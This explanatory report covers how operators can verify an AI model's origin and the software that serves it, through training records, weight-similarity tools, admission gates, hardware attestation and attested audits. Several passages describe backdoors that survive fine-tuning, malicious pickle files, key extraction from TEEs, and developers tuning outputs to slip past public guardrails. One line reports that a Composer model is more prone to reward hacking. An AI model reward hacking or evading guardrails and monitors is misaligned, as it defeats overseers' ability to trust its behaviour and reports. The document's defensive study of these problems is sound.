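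A developer can make a small run repeatable on one type of machine by fixing the random seed and using operations that always add numbers in the same order, though this often slows the run. On a large cluster, machines fail and engineers restart the run from saved copies, sometimes with different settings, and an exact repeat would have to reproduce all of that. An auditor could instead repeat a short stretch between two saved copies and check that the result is close to the original. The check has to allow for rounding differences, though, so a careful attacker might make a change small enough to pass.

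Quantization is easier to repeat than training, as Liu and Tsai's rebuilt files showed, because the conversion is short and processes the weights only once. An operator might therefore be able to verify a model's quantization but have to trust its training record.

AIBoMGen, a proof-of-concept training platform, produces records of this kind. It runs a developer's training job and, as a neutral observer, records the datasets, the model's details and the software environment. It then signs a bill of materials containing their digests. Its designers report that in their tests it detected unauthorised changes to every type of file it covered, and they describe its effect on performance as negligible.

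The overhead would plausibly stay low for much larger runs, because the platform mostly has to hash files. At one gigabyte a second, hashing a 140-gigabyte set of weights takes under two and a half minutes. A dataset of 60 terabytes, roughly 15 trillion tokens of text, would take about 17 hours on one machine or 10 minutes on a hundred machines, while a frontier training run lasts weeks or months. AIBoMGen's tests don't show how well the method handles restarts, thousands of chips or data that the model generates itself, and those seem more likely to cause trouble than the hashing.

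The record is also much weaker evidence if the platform isn't independent of the developer. AIBoMGen's design protects against a dishonest developer only if the platform can be trusted, but large AI companies generally control their own training systems and could sign a false record. Even a trustworthy platform would record the wrong dataset if somebody had pointed it there, much as LiteLLM's pipeline recorded the wrong repository. The hospital couldn't detect this, because Example Health's clinic notes are private. It can, however, compare the digest of the base weights with the one Base Lab publishes. If the two match and the platform can be trusted, the hospital knows which model the fine-tuning started from.

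## Composer 2 and models of uncertain origin: what to do when records are missing

Most companies that sell access to a model don't give customers a training record to check, and some don't say which model they started from. On 19 March 2026 Anysphere, the US company that makes the programming tool Cursor, released a model called Composer 2 without naming its base model. Within hours a developer found signs in Cursor's network traffic that Anysphere had built it on Kimi K2.5, an openly published model from Moonshot AI in Beijing.

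### How the base model came out

In its launch post, *Introducing Composer 2* (2026), Cursor credited the model's quality to its "first continued pretraining run", followed by reinforcement learning. Continued pretraining means training an existing model further on a large body of text, in this case mostly code. A specialist could have inferred that Composer 2 was built on an earlier model, but not whose model it was.

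VentureBeat reports that a developer who posts as Fynn routed Cursor's traffic through a proxy, a program that displays requests before passing them on. One request contained the model identifier "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast". The previous version, Composer 1.5, had blocked this kind of interception, and Cursor soon blocked it for Composer 2 too.

Cursor could have chosen a different label for the model, so the identifier became strong evidence only when both companies confirmed it. According to Financial Express' *Cursor Composer 2-Kimi K2.5 controversy*, Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said that about a quarter of the computing used to train the final model had gone into the base and the rest into Cursor's own training. Aman Sanger, a co-founder, said it "was a miss to not mention the Kimi base". Willison (2026) reproduces Moonshot's reply, in which the company said that Cursor used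 the model through the hosting company Fireworks AI under an authorised commercial partnership, and that it was proud Kimi provided the foundation.

Later in March, Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) named Kimi K2.5 as the base model and described the training, but customers still don't have the full record. Composer 2.5, released in May, started from the same Kimi checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights), and the DeepLearning.AI article *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists the additional training data for Composer 2.5 as undisclosed.

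### What an operator can't decide without the origin

**Whether earlier evaluations apply.** Anyone who had tested Kimi K2.5 before March had tested a quite different system from Composer 2. Cursor ran both models on three sets of coding tasks:

| Test | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| CursorBench (Cursor's own tasks) | 36.0 | 61.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 61.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.7 |

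Moonshot's own figure for Kimi on the last test is 73.0, so much of that gap may come from the way Cursor ran the test. The other two gaps are harder to explain this way. Cursor also noticed new behaviours during reinforcement learning, such as long passages of reasoning in code comments, and sometimes added rewards to correct them. These coding results don't show whether the model's refusals of dangerous requests also changed. An operator who knew the lineage would at least know which earlier safety reports to read and which tests to repeat.

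A model may inherit a known flaw from the model it was built on. *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which researchers planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers, and found that it survived later fine-tuning. The researchers had designed those backdoors to last, so the experiments don't show that every flaw is passed on. If somebody found a backdoor in Kimi K2.5, Composer 2 customers would have a reason to test for it, but those who didn't know that Composer 2 was built on Kimi K2.5 would probably ignore the warning.

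A model's origin can determine which licence or purchasing rule applies. Kimi K2.5's modified MIT licence permits commercial use. VentureBeat suggests that Cursor may not have met the licence's attribution requirements at launch. Moonshot's statement makes a dispute look unlikely, though it doesn't mention attribution.

Purchasing rules can depend on different facts about the same model. If a hospital is barred from sending data to servers in China, Composer 2 might pass, since Moonshot says that Cursor reaches the model through Fireworks AI, but the hospital would have to check who runs the servers and where. If the hospital is barred from using weights developed in China, Composer 2 fails wherever the servers are. In a 29 April letter to Anysphere, the House Committee on Homeland Security and House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026) asked about both the servers and the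 developer's nationality.

A legal article on Mondaq gives the example of a factory whose AI inspection tool starts missing defects after the vendor updates the model. The cause could be corrupted training data, a tampered model file, a vulnerable library, an outside service the vendor never mentioned, or ordinary decline in accuracy. Without a list of components and an update history, the factory has no good way to tell which of these is the cause or to show who should pay.

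### Comparing weights to find a model's relatives

An operator that has a model's weights can look for related models without the publisher's help. In April 2026, Cisco released the Model Provenance Kit, a free tool that estimates whether two models share an origin. It can compare a given pair or check one model against a database of about 150 base models.

The kit first compares the models' architectures (the number and size of the layers and how they connect). This takes milliseconds because the kit doesn't load any weights. Cisco says that two models with identical specifications can be "confidently classified as related" at this stage. That conclusion seems premature, because a laboratory can copy a published design and train its own weights from scratch, and Cisco also says that a configuration file can't show whether weights were copied. An operator for whom the answer matters should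 run the second stage whatever the first one finds.

In the second stage, the kit takes five signals from the weights:

- *Embedding anchor similarity.* A model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers called an embedding. The kit compares how the embeddings are arranged relative to one another, a pattern that differs between training runs and survives fine-tuning.
- *Embedding norm distribution.* The kit compares the magnitudes of the embeddings, which reflect how often each token appeared in training.
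- *Norm layer fingerprint.* Small normalisation layers keep the numbers inside the model within a workable range, and fine-tuning barely changes them.
- *Layer energy profile.* The kit measures how the overall size of the weights rises and falls from the first layer to the last.
- *Weight-value cosine.* The kit compares a sample of the weights directly.

The fifth signal shows how the method differs from comparing digests. The cosine similarity of two lists of weights *a* and *b* is

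cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + …) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

where |*a*| is the square root of the sum of the squares of *a*'s entries. Take a parent with the weights (0.30, −0.20, 0.50) and a fine-tuned copy with (0.31, −0.18, 0.49). Their similarity is 0.999, although the digests of the two files would have nothing in common. An unrelated model with (−0.20, 0.45, 0.30) scores 0 against the parent. With millions of weights, independently trained models score close to zero because the positive and negative products mostly cancel.

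The kit combines the signals into a score from 0 to 1, leaving out any it can't compute. It also compares tokenizers but excludes the result from the score, since unrelated models often use the same tokenizer.

Cisco tested the kit on 111 pairs of models, 55 related and 56 unrelated, and counted a score of 0.70 or more as a match. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* reports an accuracy of 96.4 per cent, a precision of 98.1 per cent (the share of reported matches that were correct) and a recall of 94.6 per cent (the share of related pairs that the kit found). The kit found every ordinary fine-tuned or quantized descendant. It also correctly classified OpenLLaMA, an independent reproduction of Meta's Llama design, as unrelated to Llama 2.

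Cisco attributes all four misclassified pairs to extreme changes, such as distilling a 12-layer model into one with 4 layers or rebuilding the vocabulary. That explains missed matches between related models, but the precision figure implies that one of the errors was a false match between unrelated models.

At a rate of one false match in 56, a search against 150 unrelated models would produce between two and three false matches. The real figure may well be lower, since Cisco deliberately chose difficult pairs, but an operator should treat a single match as a lead to follow up. The operator also has to download a set of stored weight features before searching. Without them, according to Cisco's *Model provenance detection and family identification toolkit*, the search uses only the metadata and tokenizer, which are weaker evidence.

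Chang and colleagues, from Cisco and the company VAIL, tried the kit on NVIDIA's Nemotron models. According to NVIDIA's documentation, some of these started from Alibaba's Qwen weights, some from Meta's Llama, and some from NVIDIA's own. For each of 37 Nemotron models, they found the 15 most similar models in a catalogue of 184 and counted how many were Qwen models. Qwen models made up 12.0 per cent of the whole catalogue.

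| Documented base | Nemotron models | Average Qwen share of the nearest 15 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 22 | 20.9% | 7–33% |
| NVIDIA's own | 9 | 11.9% | 7–33% |
| Llama | 6 | 0.0% | 0% |

The averages follow the documented ancestry, but the ranges for the top two rows are the same, so an operator couldn't reliably use this count to determine whether a particular model had a Qwen base. Comparing the model directly with a suspected parent is a better use of the kit.

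Under the rules Cisco wrote to accompany the kit, similarity is not enough to establish descent, which requires official documentation naming the parent, verification of the checkpoints, or an authoritative outside analysis. Chang and colleagues are more careful than Cisco's announcement, which likens the kit to a DNA test.

Even proof of a model's parentage wouldn't show that a safety test still applies to it. Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 have the same parent, but *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that Cursor warned the newer model is more prone to reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in a task's scoring instead of doing the task. An operator still needs a matching digest to confirm that a file is the one an evaluator tested.

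Composer 2's customers couldn't have used the kit, because they never receive the weights. Cursor could run it, or give an auditor access to the weights. Anyone else can test only the service's answers, which is a separate method with its own problems.

### A gate for incoming models

An operator that downloads many models needs a routine for those with missing records. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes an admission gate, a checkpoint that every model, dataset or software package must pass before anyone trains with it or deploys it.

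The gate checks for two sets of signed statements, which the paper calls training claims and release claims. Training claims describe how the developer made the model. They contain much the same information as an SLSA-style training record, plus the run's times and logs. Release claims cover what a user needs to know to run the model safely: its name, digest, signer (if any) and file format; whether it comes with program code; the results of malware scans and basic tests; and the permissions it needs, such as network access.

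The gate then checks the format, verifies any signatures, and scans the files without running them. It can also use reports from security tools that monitor the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment. It allows the model, blocks it, or quarantines it for a person to examine, and records the reasons. Models that pass still run with limited permissions, restricted network access and central logging.

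In the paper's worked example, a team downloads an unsigned model and tokenizer from a public repository for fine-tuning. The model is in a format that can run code when a program loads it. The best-known such format is Python's pickle, which stores instructions for rebuilding the data. An attacker can add an instruction that, for example, sends the machine's passwords elsewhere. Safer formats such as safetensors hold only the model's weights and a description of their layout.

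The gate applies its format policy and scans the files for embedded scripts. Because the claims are incomplete, it quarantines the model and records what is missing, what the scan found, and the suggested remedies, which are to convert the model to a permitted format or to obtain a signature or provenance. If the organisation has a sandbox, it can load the model there, and the gate would block the model after signs such as an unexpected program starting or an attempt to reach the internet.

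The two remedies solve different problems, though the paper offers them as alternatives. Converting the file removes the code, but the team still doesn't know who trained the weights. A signed pickle file can still run malicious code, even though the signature identifies its publisher. A careful operator would want both, and would convert the file inside the sandbox because reading the original could run the code. It would also record the old and new digests.

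Tan and colleagues' position paper contains a plan for experiments but no results, so nobody knows yet how many attacks the gate would catch or how much it would slow people down. They plan to measure coverage as the share of attack steps at which at least one of the gate's policies fires. A gate that quarantined everything would probably score very well on that measure, so their planned count of false alarms on harmless models matters just as much. Because so few publishers sign their models, the quarantine could fill up quickly.

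### What missing records say about a model

A missing record is a gap in the evidence, and by itself it says little about whether the model is harmful. Suppose that 1 model in 1,000 is malicious, and that 90 per cent of malicious models and 80 per cent of harmless ones have no signature. (These figures are invented.) Among unsigned models, the malicious share is then

(0.001 × 0.9) / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.8) ≈ 0.0011

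or about 1.1 in 1,000. The missing signature has hardly changed the odds, because most harmless models lack one too. It would count for much more if nearly every honest publisher signed.

Cursor knew what its base model was and chose not to disclose it, which is a bit different from missing a file. VentureBeat points to commercial reasons for the silence, namely Cursor's valuation of nearly $30 billion as an AI research company and customers' wariness of Chinese suppliers. The omission is a fair reason to trust Cursor's announcements less, but it isn't evidence of a fault in the model. The House committees' letter requests any backdoor assessments Anysphere has made but cites no backdoor in Composer 2.

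### Refusing, restricting, testing and contracting

Refusal makes most sense when a rule concerns the origin itself. If the hospital may not use weights from a certain country or under a certain licence, testing cannot make an undocumented model acceptable, and the supplier has to document the origin or lose the sale. Cursor may end up rejecting models because of their origin. *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) describes a House report from November in which Anysphere tells the committees that it "plans to explore" phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk. Refusing every model with missing records would rule out a large share of available models, most of them presumably harmless, and the replacement might be no better documented.

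Restricted use limits the damage if the model turns out to be bad. The hospital could let a coding assistant work on its public website but not on the software that handles prescriptions, and give it no passwords and no open internet access. This works best against theft and sabotage, and less well against bad output that people move out of the restricted area themselves, such as subtly flawed code that a programmer copies into another system.

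For most safety questions, fresh evaluation is the best of the four, because the operator tests the system it will actually use and doesn't need to know where it came from. If 1,000 varied requests produce no failure, the operator can be about 95 per cent confident that the failure rate on similar requests is below 0.3 per cent (roughly 3 divided by the number of tests). This doesn't extend to requests unlike those tested, so a backdoor that responds to one unusual phrase will almost certainly escape a test that doesn't include the phrase. With a hosted model, the result holds only until the provider changes something.

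Contract terms can cover that last problem. Lawyers writing on Mondaq recommend requiring a bill of materials, a history of the model's training and changes, notice before material changes, and a right to audit. They also recommend that the vendor impose the same duties on its own suppliers. This would matter for a product like Composer 2, because customers buy it from Cursor, which accesses Moonshot's model through Fireworks AI. If a vendor won't disclose its base model directly, it could tell an independent reviewer or place the details in escrow, where a third party holds them until an agreed event such as a security incident.

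A contract mostly helps after something has gone wrong, when the customer needs documents and somebody to hold responsible. Until then the customer has to rely on the vendor's word, which the same lawyers warn may not be enough for serious litigation or a forensic investigation. Small customers often have to accept a vendor's standard terms, so their realistic course is probably to test the service before relying on it and regularly afterward, and to keep it away from anything that would seriously harm them if stolen or corrupted.

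## Apple's Private Cloud Compute: hardware evidence of the running software

Between tests, customers of a hosted service usually have to trust what the provider tells them about which software is running. Apple tries to make this unnecessary in Private Cloud Compute (PCC), the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) found in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* that summarising an email, for example, uses PCC, while proofreading a text stays on the device.

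Apple announced Private Cloud Compute (PCC) in June 2024 as a privacy measure. Apple promises that PCC uses a person's data only to answer the request and then deletes it. To make this promise checkable, Apple had to give each device a way to find out which software a remote server has loaded. An operator checking whether a service is the one that was tested needs the same information.

### From start-up to an encrypted request

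Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the launch post, describes servers built around Apple's own chips. Each has a Secure Enclave, a separate security processor that holds cryptographic keys. The check has five steps:

1. As the server starts, it computes digests of its software. According to Apple's general documentation for its devices, the chip stores such digests in hardware registers, and the Secure Enclave includes them in the reports it signs.
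2. The Secure Enclave loads a list of the programs that may run. Apple has signed this list and approved it for that particular server, and nobody can change it while the server is running.
3. Apple enters the measurements of all the code in each release in a public transparency log.
4. When somebody makes a request, their device receives a short list of servers that are probably free. It checks each server's certificate and compares the measurements in its report with the releases in the log.
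5. The device encrypts the request so that only the servers that passed can decrypt it.

If an Apple engineer added a line of code that saved a copy of every request, the altered software would have a new measurement. Apple would have to publish that measurement in the log, where researchers could find it, or users' devices would not send the server anything it could read.

PCC also makes it hard to single out one user. An outside company relays the requests, which hides the sender's IP address from Apple, and the request's credentials don't identify the person. Apple intends this to stop an attacker from steering a chosen person's data to a compromised server. It would also make it harder for a provider to send an evaluator's questions to a specially prepared machine.

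Apple promises to publish each release's software within 90 days of its entry in the log, or sooner if an update becomes available. A device may therefore use a release for some weeks before outsiders can examine it. When Apple publishes the files, outsiders will already know which measurement the files should have.

### What outside researchers can inspect

In October 2024 Apple opened its research tools to everyone. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes a virtual environment that runs the server software on an ordinary Mac, with small changes to the boot process and the kernel.

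| Part of PCC | What researchers can use |
|---|---|
| Release history | The log, and a tool that checks its consistency |
| Programs | The binaries of each production release |
| A running server | A simulated one on a Mac |
| Source code | Selected security components, under a restricted licence |
| Model | Demonstration models in the simulation |

Apple offers up to $100,000 to anyone who finds a way to run unattested code on a PCC server, because the attestation report would then no longer match the running software.

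Apple's builds aren't reproducible, as Dittmar and colleagues point out, so outsiders can't compile the published source and compare the result with the log. They have to reverse-engineer the binaries, the form of a program that a computer runs, which are much harder for people to read than source code.

A device attaches tokens to each PCC request to show that it is entitled to use the service. In Apple's published source code, the server checks the signature on one of these tokens. In one experiment, the researchers overwrote that signature with zeros, and the server processed the request anyway. They concluded that the check exists but doesn't seem to be active. An attacker would gain little from this, because the server still requires a second, valid token. But anyone who relied on the published source would have been wrong about how the server behaved, even though its remote attestation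 was valid.

### Whether the measurement covers the model

Apple protects the model files and code on a PCC server with the same integrity mechanism that Macs use for their system files. It combines the files' digests into a single signed root, much as a transparency log does, and the system won't read data that doesn't match. Altering the weights on the server's disk would therefore cause an error.

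This evidence doesn't show the user which weights the server has. Apple commits only to covering "all code" in the log and the remote attestation. Weights are data, and the launch post doesn't mention a digest of them when describing either one. The cautious reading is that the measurement identifies the software and a separate check protects the model.

Apple may also be able to change the model without publishing a new software release. Apple's 2026 security guide has a topic on settings and "cloud-distributed assets" that manage a server's behaviour between restarts, according to a copy of the topic list on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to company documents. If those assets include the weights, Apple could make an update like OpenAI's April 2025 change to GPT-4o without changing the measured software.

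Days after Apple announced Private Cloud Compute, the security company Trail of Bits, in *PCC* (2024), repeated a question from the cryptographer Matthew Green about how much of the machine-learning code Apple would open to auditors. Trail of Bits researchers had already demonstrated an attack called Sleepy Pickle, which swaps a model's weights as a program loads them, so an auditor would want to examine the loading program as well as the files on disk.

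### Adding a test report

A successful check shows the user that the servers able to read the request have loaded a release Apple published. Researchers may have studied that release closely or not at all, and either way the check does not show how often the model gives dangerous advice.

To confirm that a release runs the evaluated model, an evaluator would have to publish a test report that identifies the release by its measurement in the log and the model by the digest of its weights. Apple would also have to include that digest in the remote attestation or sign a statement of which weights each release uses. Attestable Audits, a research design, takes the more direct approach of running the test itself inside a TEE.

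The evaluator would also need to record the adapter and tokenizer along with the weights. Dittmar and colleagues found that each request names a model, an adapter and a tokenizer, so two features on the same phone might use the same weights with different adapters.

The device would then need a stricter rule. It accepts a release because Apple has logged it, but a hospital that relies on an evaluation would want it to accept only the releases the evaluator tested. A new security fix would keep the hospital from using the system until somebody repeated the test or judged the change harmless, which could be burdensome because Apple updates the software often.

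Dittmar and colleagues had difficulty benchmarking PCC without these links. Apple offers outside programmers no interface to PCC, so the team disabled security protections on a Mac and built its own chat program. Each token worked for about 1,000 requests before Apple blocked it until the next day, so the team had to collect tokens from several devices. The tests ran from December 2025 to early March 2026, and Apple announced a new model in January. To check whether the model had changed during the tests, the researchers repeated some earlier requests and got the same answers.

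The researchers' scores on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, were noticeably below Apple's published ones when they used the prompting method Apple described in 2024. Their possible explanations include different settings, a different version of the questions, and a slight difference between the model Apple serves and the one it benchmarked. If Apple had published a digest of the benchmarked model with its scores and included a digest of the served model in each server's report, the researchers could have checked the last explanation by comparing the two digests.

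### Processors and graphics processors on rented machines

A company that wants similar evidence for its own model can rent a confidential virtual machine, which is an operating system and its programs running inside a TEE. Large models also need graphics processors (GPUs), which require a separate attestation report.

Encryption alone doesn't solve the problem. *Confidential Inference Paper*, published by Anthropic in 2025, explains that the chip has to multiply the actual weights by the actual inputs, so both must be readable while the model runs. If the processor is protected but the GPU isn't, the weights and the patients' questions pass into memory that the cloud company may be able to read.

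NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* sets out the procedure. Applied to Example Health, the fictional company that supplies the hospital's model, it would run like this:

1. Example Health builds and signs an image of the virtual machine. It encrypts the weights and gives the key to a key service, with rules for releasing it.
2. The cloud company starts the machine from that image.
3. A verifier sends a nonce. Software inside the machine collects a report from the processor, a report from the GPU and measurements of the loaded software, all bound to the nonce.
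4. The verifier compares everything with its reference values. It rejects old evidence, unexpected firmware, disabled security features and GPUs in an unapproved state.
5. The key service sends the key over a secure channel, and the machine decrypts the weights in protected memory.

The processor's report identifies the software that the virtual machine loaded, while the GPU's report covers the GPU's own hardware and state, including whether its protection is on. A verifier who checked only the GPU's report wouldn't know which program was sending work to the GPU.

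The nonce proves that both reports are fresh, but they could still come from two different machines that received the same nonce. The verifier relies on the measured software to be confident that the GPU is attached to the right machine, because that software collects the GPU's report and sets up an encrypted connection to the GPU.

Changes to the kernel, the drivers or the inference server alter the measurements, according to NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle*. But the machine can fetch the weights from outside the image after it starts, so the software measurement doesn't necessarily identify the model here either.

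The encryption can fill part of this gap. MITRE's *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026), a draft from a US non-profit research organisation, treats the integrity of model weights as a separate control and bases it on authenticated encryption, in which decryption fails if even one bit of the file has changed. Successful decryption therefore shows that someone with the key encrypted that exact file. But if Example Health encrypted two versions of its model with the same key, the machine could load either, so the evaluator would still need a digest.

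### One changed measurement, no key

OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing, turned this procedure into a proposed standard in September 2026. Its Weight Custody Manifest is for developers who let customers run a model on the customers' own machines but don't want them to copy it. The developer withholds the weights from unapproved software, just as Apple's devices withhold requests from it.

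Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* describes the format of the manifest, which identifies the encrypted weights and lists the measurements of the serving programs that may use them. The builder, who made the model, and the custodian, who runs the key service, both sign it. The key service keeps its own record of which manifest applies, because otherwise a customer could write, sign and submit a more permissive one.

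The published example makes two requests to the key service, the first from the approved serving program and the second from a modified one. The measurements below are invented and shortened, but the outcomes are the same as in the example.

| | Approved program | Modified program |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement in the manifest | 5e2b90c7 | 5e2b90c7 |
| Measurement in the report | 5e2b90c7 | d84f16a3 |
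| Signatures on the manifest | Valid | Valid |
| Key released | Yes | No |

The key service returned "measurement not in accepted_measurements" as the reason for the refusal. The builder and custodian have to approve the new measurement before the program can load the model, whether the modification was an attempt to copy the weights or a harmless bug fix.

The service encrypts any key it releases to a temporary public key that the remote attestation covers. An attacker who passed along another machine's valid report would therefore receive a key they could not decrypt. The program must also renew its permission at set intervals, and if it misses a renewal, it must stop serving and erase the key.

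The hospital could use the manifest to connect the deployed model to an evaluation. If the manifest listed only the weights and serving program identified in the evaluator's report, the key service would not unlock that model for an untested program. The check would not cover a system prompt that the program later reads from an unmeasured file.

In his article, Imran Siddique of OPAQUE points out that if an approved program has a function for exporting the weights, that function will still work.

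The example also doesn't test hardware, since it runs on synthetic evidence with a placeholder key and loads no model. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) reports that the accompanying suite of 91 checks also uses synthetic certificates and skips cryptographic verification of GPUs. OPAQUE says it has run the full exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds, but these are the company's own trials.

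### Services that offered such evidence in 2026

Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) is the clearest case of a large AI service whose users' devices check hardware evidence before every request. In June 2026 Apple extended PCC to Google's cloud, using NVIDIA GPUs, Intel processors and Google's Titan security chip. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says Apple will publish the binaries there as it does for the rest of PCC, but that the full protections will arrive gradually over a summer preview period.

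Several companies that rent out computing power offer attestation as a product:

- In March Corvex (2026) announced early availability of a service that releases a model's key only after checks on the host's hardware and software.
- In October CoreWeave, a large AI cloud company, announced attestation services for the machines its customers rent. It described confidential computing across processors, GPUs and the links between them as something it intended to add, starting with selected machines.
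- Prem, a small provider, says that its customers can verify processor and GPU reports in their own browsers.

These tools are mostly for companies that bring their own model. They help Example Health more than the hospital, which buys answers and may not see a report unless Example Health passes it on.

A buyer who did receive reports from several suppliers would have trouble comparing them. OPAQUE (2026) describes the current record formats as incompatible and has proposed a common format, TRACE, through the Linux Foundation. OPAQUE has a product to sell, but the complaint is plausible because each chip maker signs its reports with its own keys.

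*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 methods for overseeing AI models in use and finds that commercial technology already supports 15 of them. Ansari adds that this readiness depends on the deployer cooperating, and lists false statements about a model's identity among the threats. None of the 20 methods is adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state.

### The chip maker, the reference values and the building

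Users of the original PCC have to trust Apple as the chip maker, and Apple also writes the software, signs it and publishes the measurements that devices look for. The log makes Apple's choices visible and permanent, but no outsider has to approve them.

Apple has a third-party observer monitor the process of adding new servers to the system. In a report published by Apple (2025), the accountancy firm Ernst & Young examined management's claims about its controls over that process for the year to July 2025. On Google's cloud, Apple requires hardware from at least two independent vendors to attest to any component that could leak user data, so one stolen key shouldn't be enough to make a false component appear genuine.

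The reference values must also come from a trustworthy source. In NVIDIA's procedure, the model's owner sets them, and in the Weight Custody Manifest, the builder and custodian agree on them. Both arrangements suit a developer protecting its property, but an operator checking that the deployed system is the one that was tested still needs the evaluator's values.

Physical access is the hardest problem. In 2025 academic researchers showed that an attacker with access to a server could defeat protections on both Intel and AMD platforms by placing an inexpensive device between the processor and its memory. In some cases the researchers recovered the keys that sign remote attestations. Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to resist such attacks.

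According to Help Net Security, no one can tell from a valid signature whether it was made with an authorised key or one that an attacker extracted from the hardware. Corvex's press release calls the protection of weights on its machines "a certainty", which is hard to reconcile with these findings.

How much this matters depends on who has the machine. Apple assumes a sophisticated attacker may reach a server. It photographs the components at high resolution during manufacture, seals each server with a tamper switch and spreads requests so that one compromised server would receive only a small share of them. A customer who rents a machine has to rely on the cloud company's locks and staff, even though attestation is often sold as a way to avoid trusting that company. Conditions are least favourable for the Weight Custody Manifest, because the party it is meant to guard against may have the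 server in its own building and as much time as it likes.

An operator can reduce the risk by choosing a host with little reason to attack its own hardware and by asking who can enter the server room. Cryptographic proofs such as FlashProve are meant to work without trusted hardware.

### When the attested program is a safety filter

Even with sound hardware and correct reference values, attestation does not show whether the measured program does its job. In Jin and colleagues' Proof-of-Guardrail experiments, every attempt to falsify the TEE's reports failed, but the guardrails made many mistakes.

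Llama Guard 3 missed nearly half of the unsafe examples and also raised many false alarms. Only 59 per cent of the examples it flagged were unsafe, so for every 100 unsafe examples in the test it would wrongly flag about 38 harmless ones. The other guardrail, a fact-checker called Loki, caught 81 per cent of the false answers but also marked 39 per cent of the true ones as false.

Another gap in the experiment is that the measured program didn't contain Llama Guard's weights. It sent each text to an outside service that offers the model under that name. A user who verified the report would know that the program had made the request, but would have to trust the service about which model replied. The researchers say it is up to the verifier whether to trust such services.

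A dishonest developer could also exploit the design. Users need to inspect the guardrail to know what its measurement stands for, so its code has to be public. The developer can then privately test responses until it finds misleading ones that pass the guardrail. If the developer's unmeasured agent can execute commands inside the TEE, it might also bypass the guardrail. Jin and colleagues suggest limiting the unmeasured part to text prompts.

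They recommend that users ask for proof of a guardrail that the research community considers good practice, since most people can't judge a guardrail from its code. That would help against weak guardrails, but less against a developer who looks for gaps in a good one. In their example, an agent that gives financial news has bypassed its guardrail and presents a genuine proof alongside false advice.

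## Attestable Audits: tying a test result to the model that answers

Remote attestation can show the hospital which program a server has loaded, but the hospital also needs to know that the test score came from the model in use. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes running the test in one TEE and serving the model from another, which accepts only a model whose digest matches that of the tested model.

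The Cambridge researchers had in mind a case where the provider won't release the model's weights, and the auditor won't show the provider the test questions in case the provider trains the model to pass. Both use machines that belong to a cloud company.

### From the original weights to a signed answer

Every TEE in the protocol starts by loading a published software image, creating a new key pair and issuing a remote attestation that covers the image and the public key. The provider, auditor or user checks the attestation, then encrypts any secret data so that only that TEE can read it.

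Each TEE later adds digests of its inputs and outputs to a further remote attestation, so that one hardware signature covers both the software and the claim. The protocol has three steps:

1. **Preparation (optional).** The provider uploads its original model. The TEE quantizes it, returns the smaller copy and publishes a signed statement joining the digests of the two versions.
2. **Audit.** The auditor and a regulator agree on a test program and a set of questions. The provider uploads the model and the auditor uploads the test. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, so that neither side's code can interfere with the rest of the system, and publishes a signed statement joining the digests of model and test to the score.
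3. **Serving.** Another TEE fetches the earlier statements from a transparency log. The provider loads a model, and the TEE shuts down if the digest doesn't match. When a user sends a prompt, the TEE returns the answer with a signed statement joining the model's digest, the prompt, the answer and the score.

The audit releases only one overall score, which limits what the provider can learn about the questions. To serve the model, Schnabl and colleagues start a new TEE for each user session, so that nothing one user types stays in memory for the next. This could be slow, since copying the model into the TEE took up to two minutes in their prototype.

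### One question from the hospital

Suppose Example Health, the fictional supplier of the hospital's model, follows all three steps and then serves its original weights. A nurse asks the model whether two drugs are safe to take together. The digests and score below are invented.

| Step | What goes into the TEE | What the signed statement joins |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Original weights | 4be07d19 (original) and 91d5c2f8 (4-bit copy) |
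| Audit | 4-bit copy, test program and 500 questions | 91d5c2f8, 6a0fe3b4 (test) and a score of 488 out of 500 |
| Serving | Original weights and the nurse's question | 4be07d19, the question, the answer and the score |

The hospital's software first checks the serving statement's hardware signature and measurement, then looks up 4be07d19 in the preparation statement, which links it to 91d5c2f8. That value appears beside the score in the audit statement. If Example Health had tried to load a newer model, the TEE would have stopped before receiving the question. If somebody had changed the answer on its way back to the nurse, the signature check would have failed.

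The hospital can keep the serving statement and, if the answer turns out to be dangerous, use it to show a regulator which model gave the answer and what score the system reported. But the hospital can't see the 500 questions, so it has to trust the regulator's judgement that they were good.

In the protocol's published pseudocode, the TEE signs only the two digests and publishes the score separately, although Schnabl and colleagues write that the audit statement binds the score to the model and the test. Someone who could alter the score before it reached the log could change 488 to 499, and the serving TEE might then copy the false score into a statement signed by the hardware. This may be only a mistake in the listing, and including the score in the signed data would fix it.

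### Scores, speed and price

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's TEE, which runs on ordinary processors. They ran Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-weight model, quantized to 4 bits. The model answered 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: multiple-choice questions (MMLU), news articles to summarise (XSum), and user messages that sometimes provoke toxic answers (ToxicChat).

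For comparison, they ran the same 4-bit model without a TEE on four and eight processor cores, and a 16-bit version on an NVIDIA L40S GPU.

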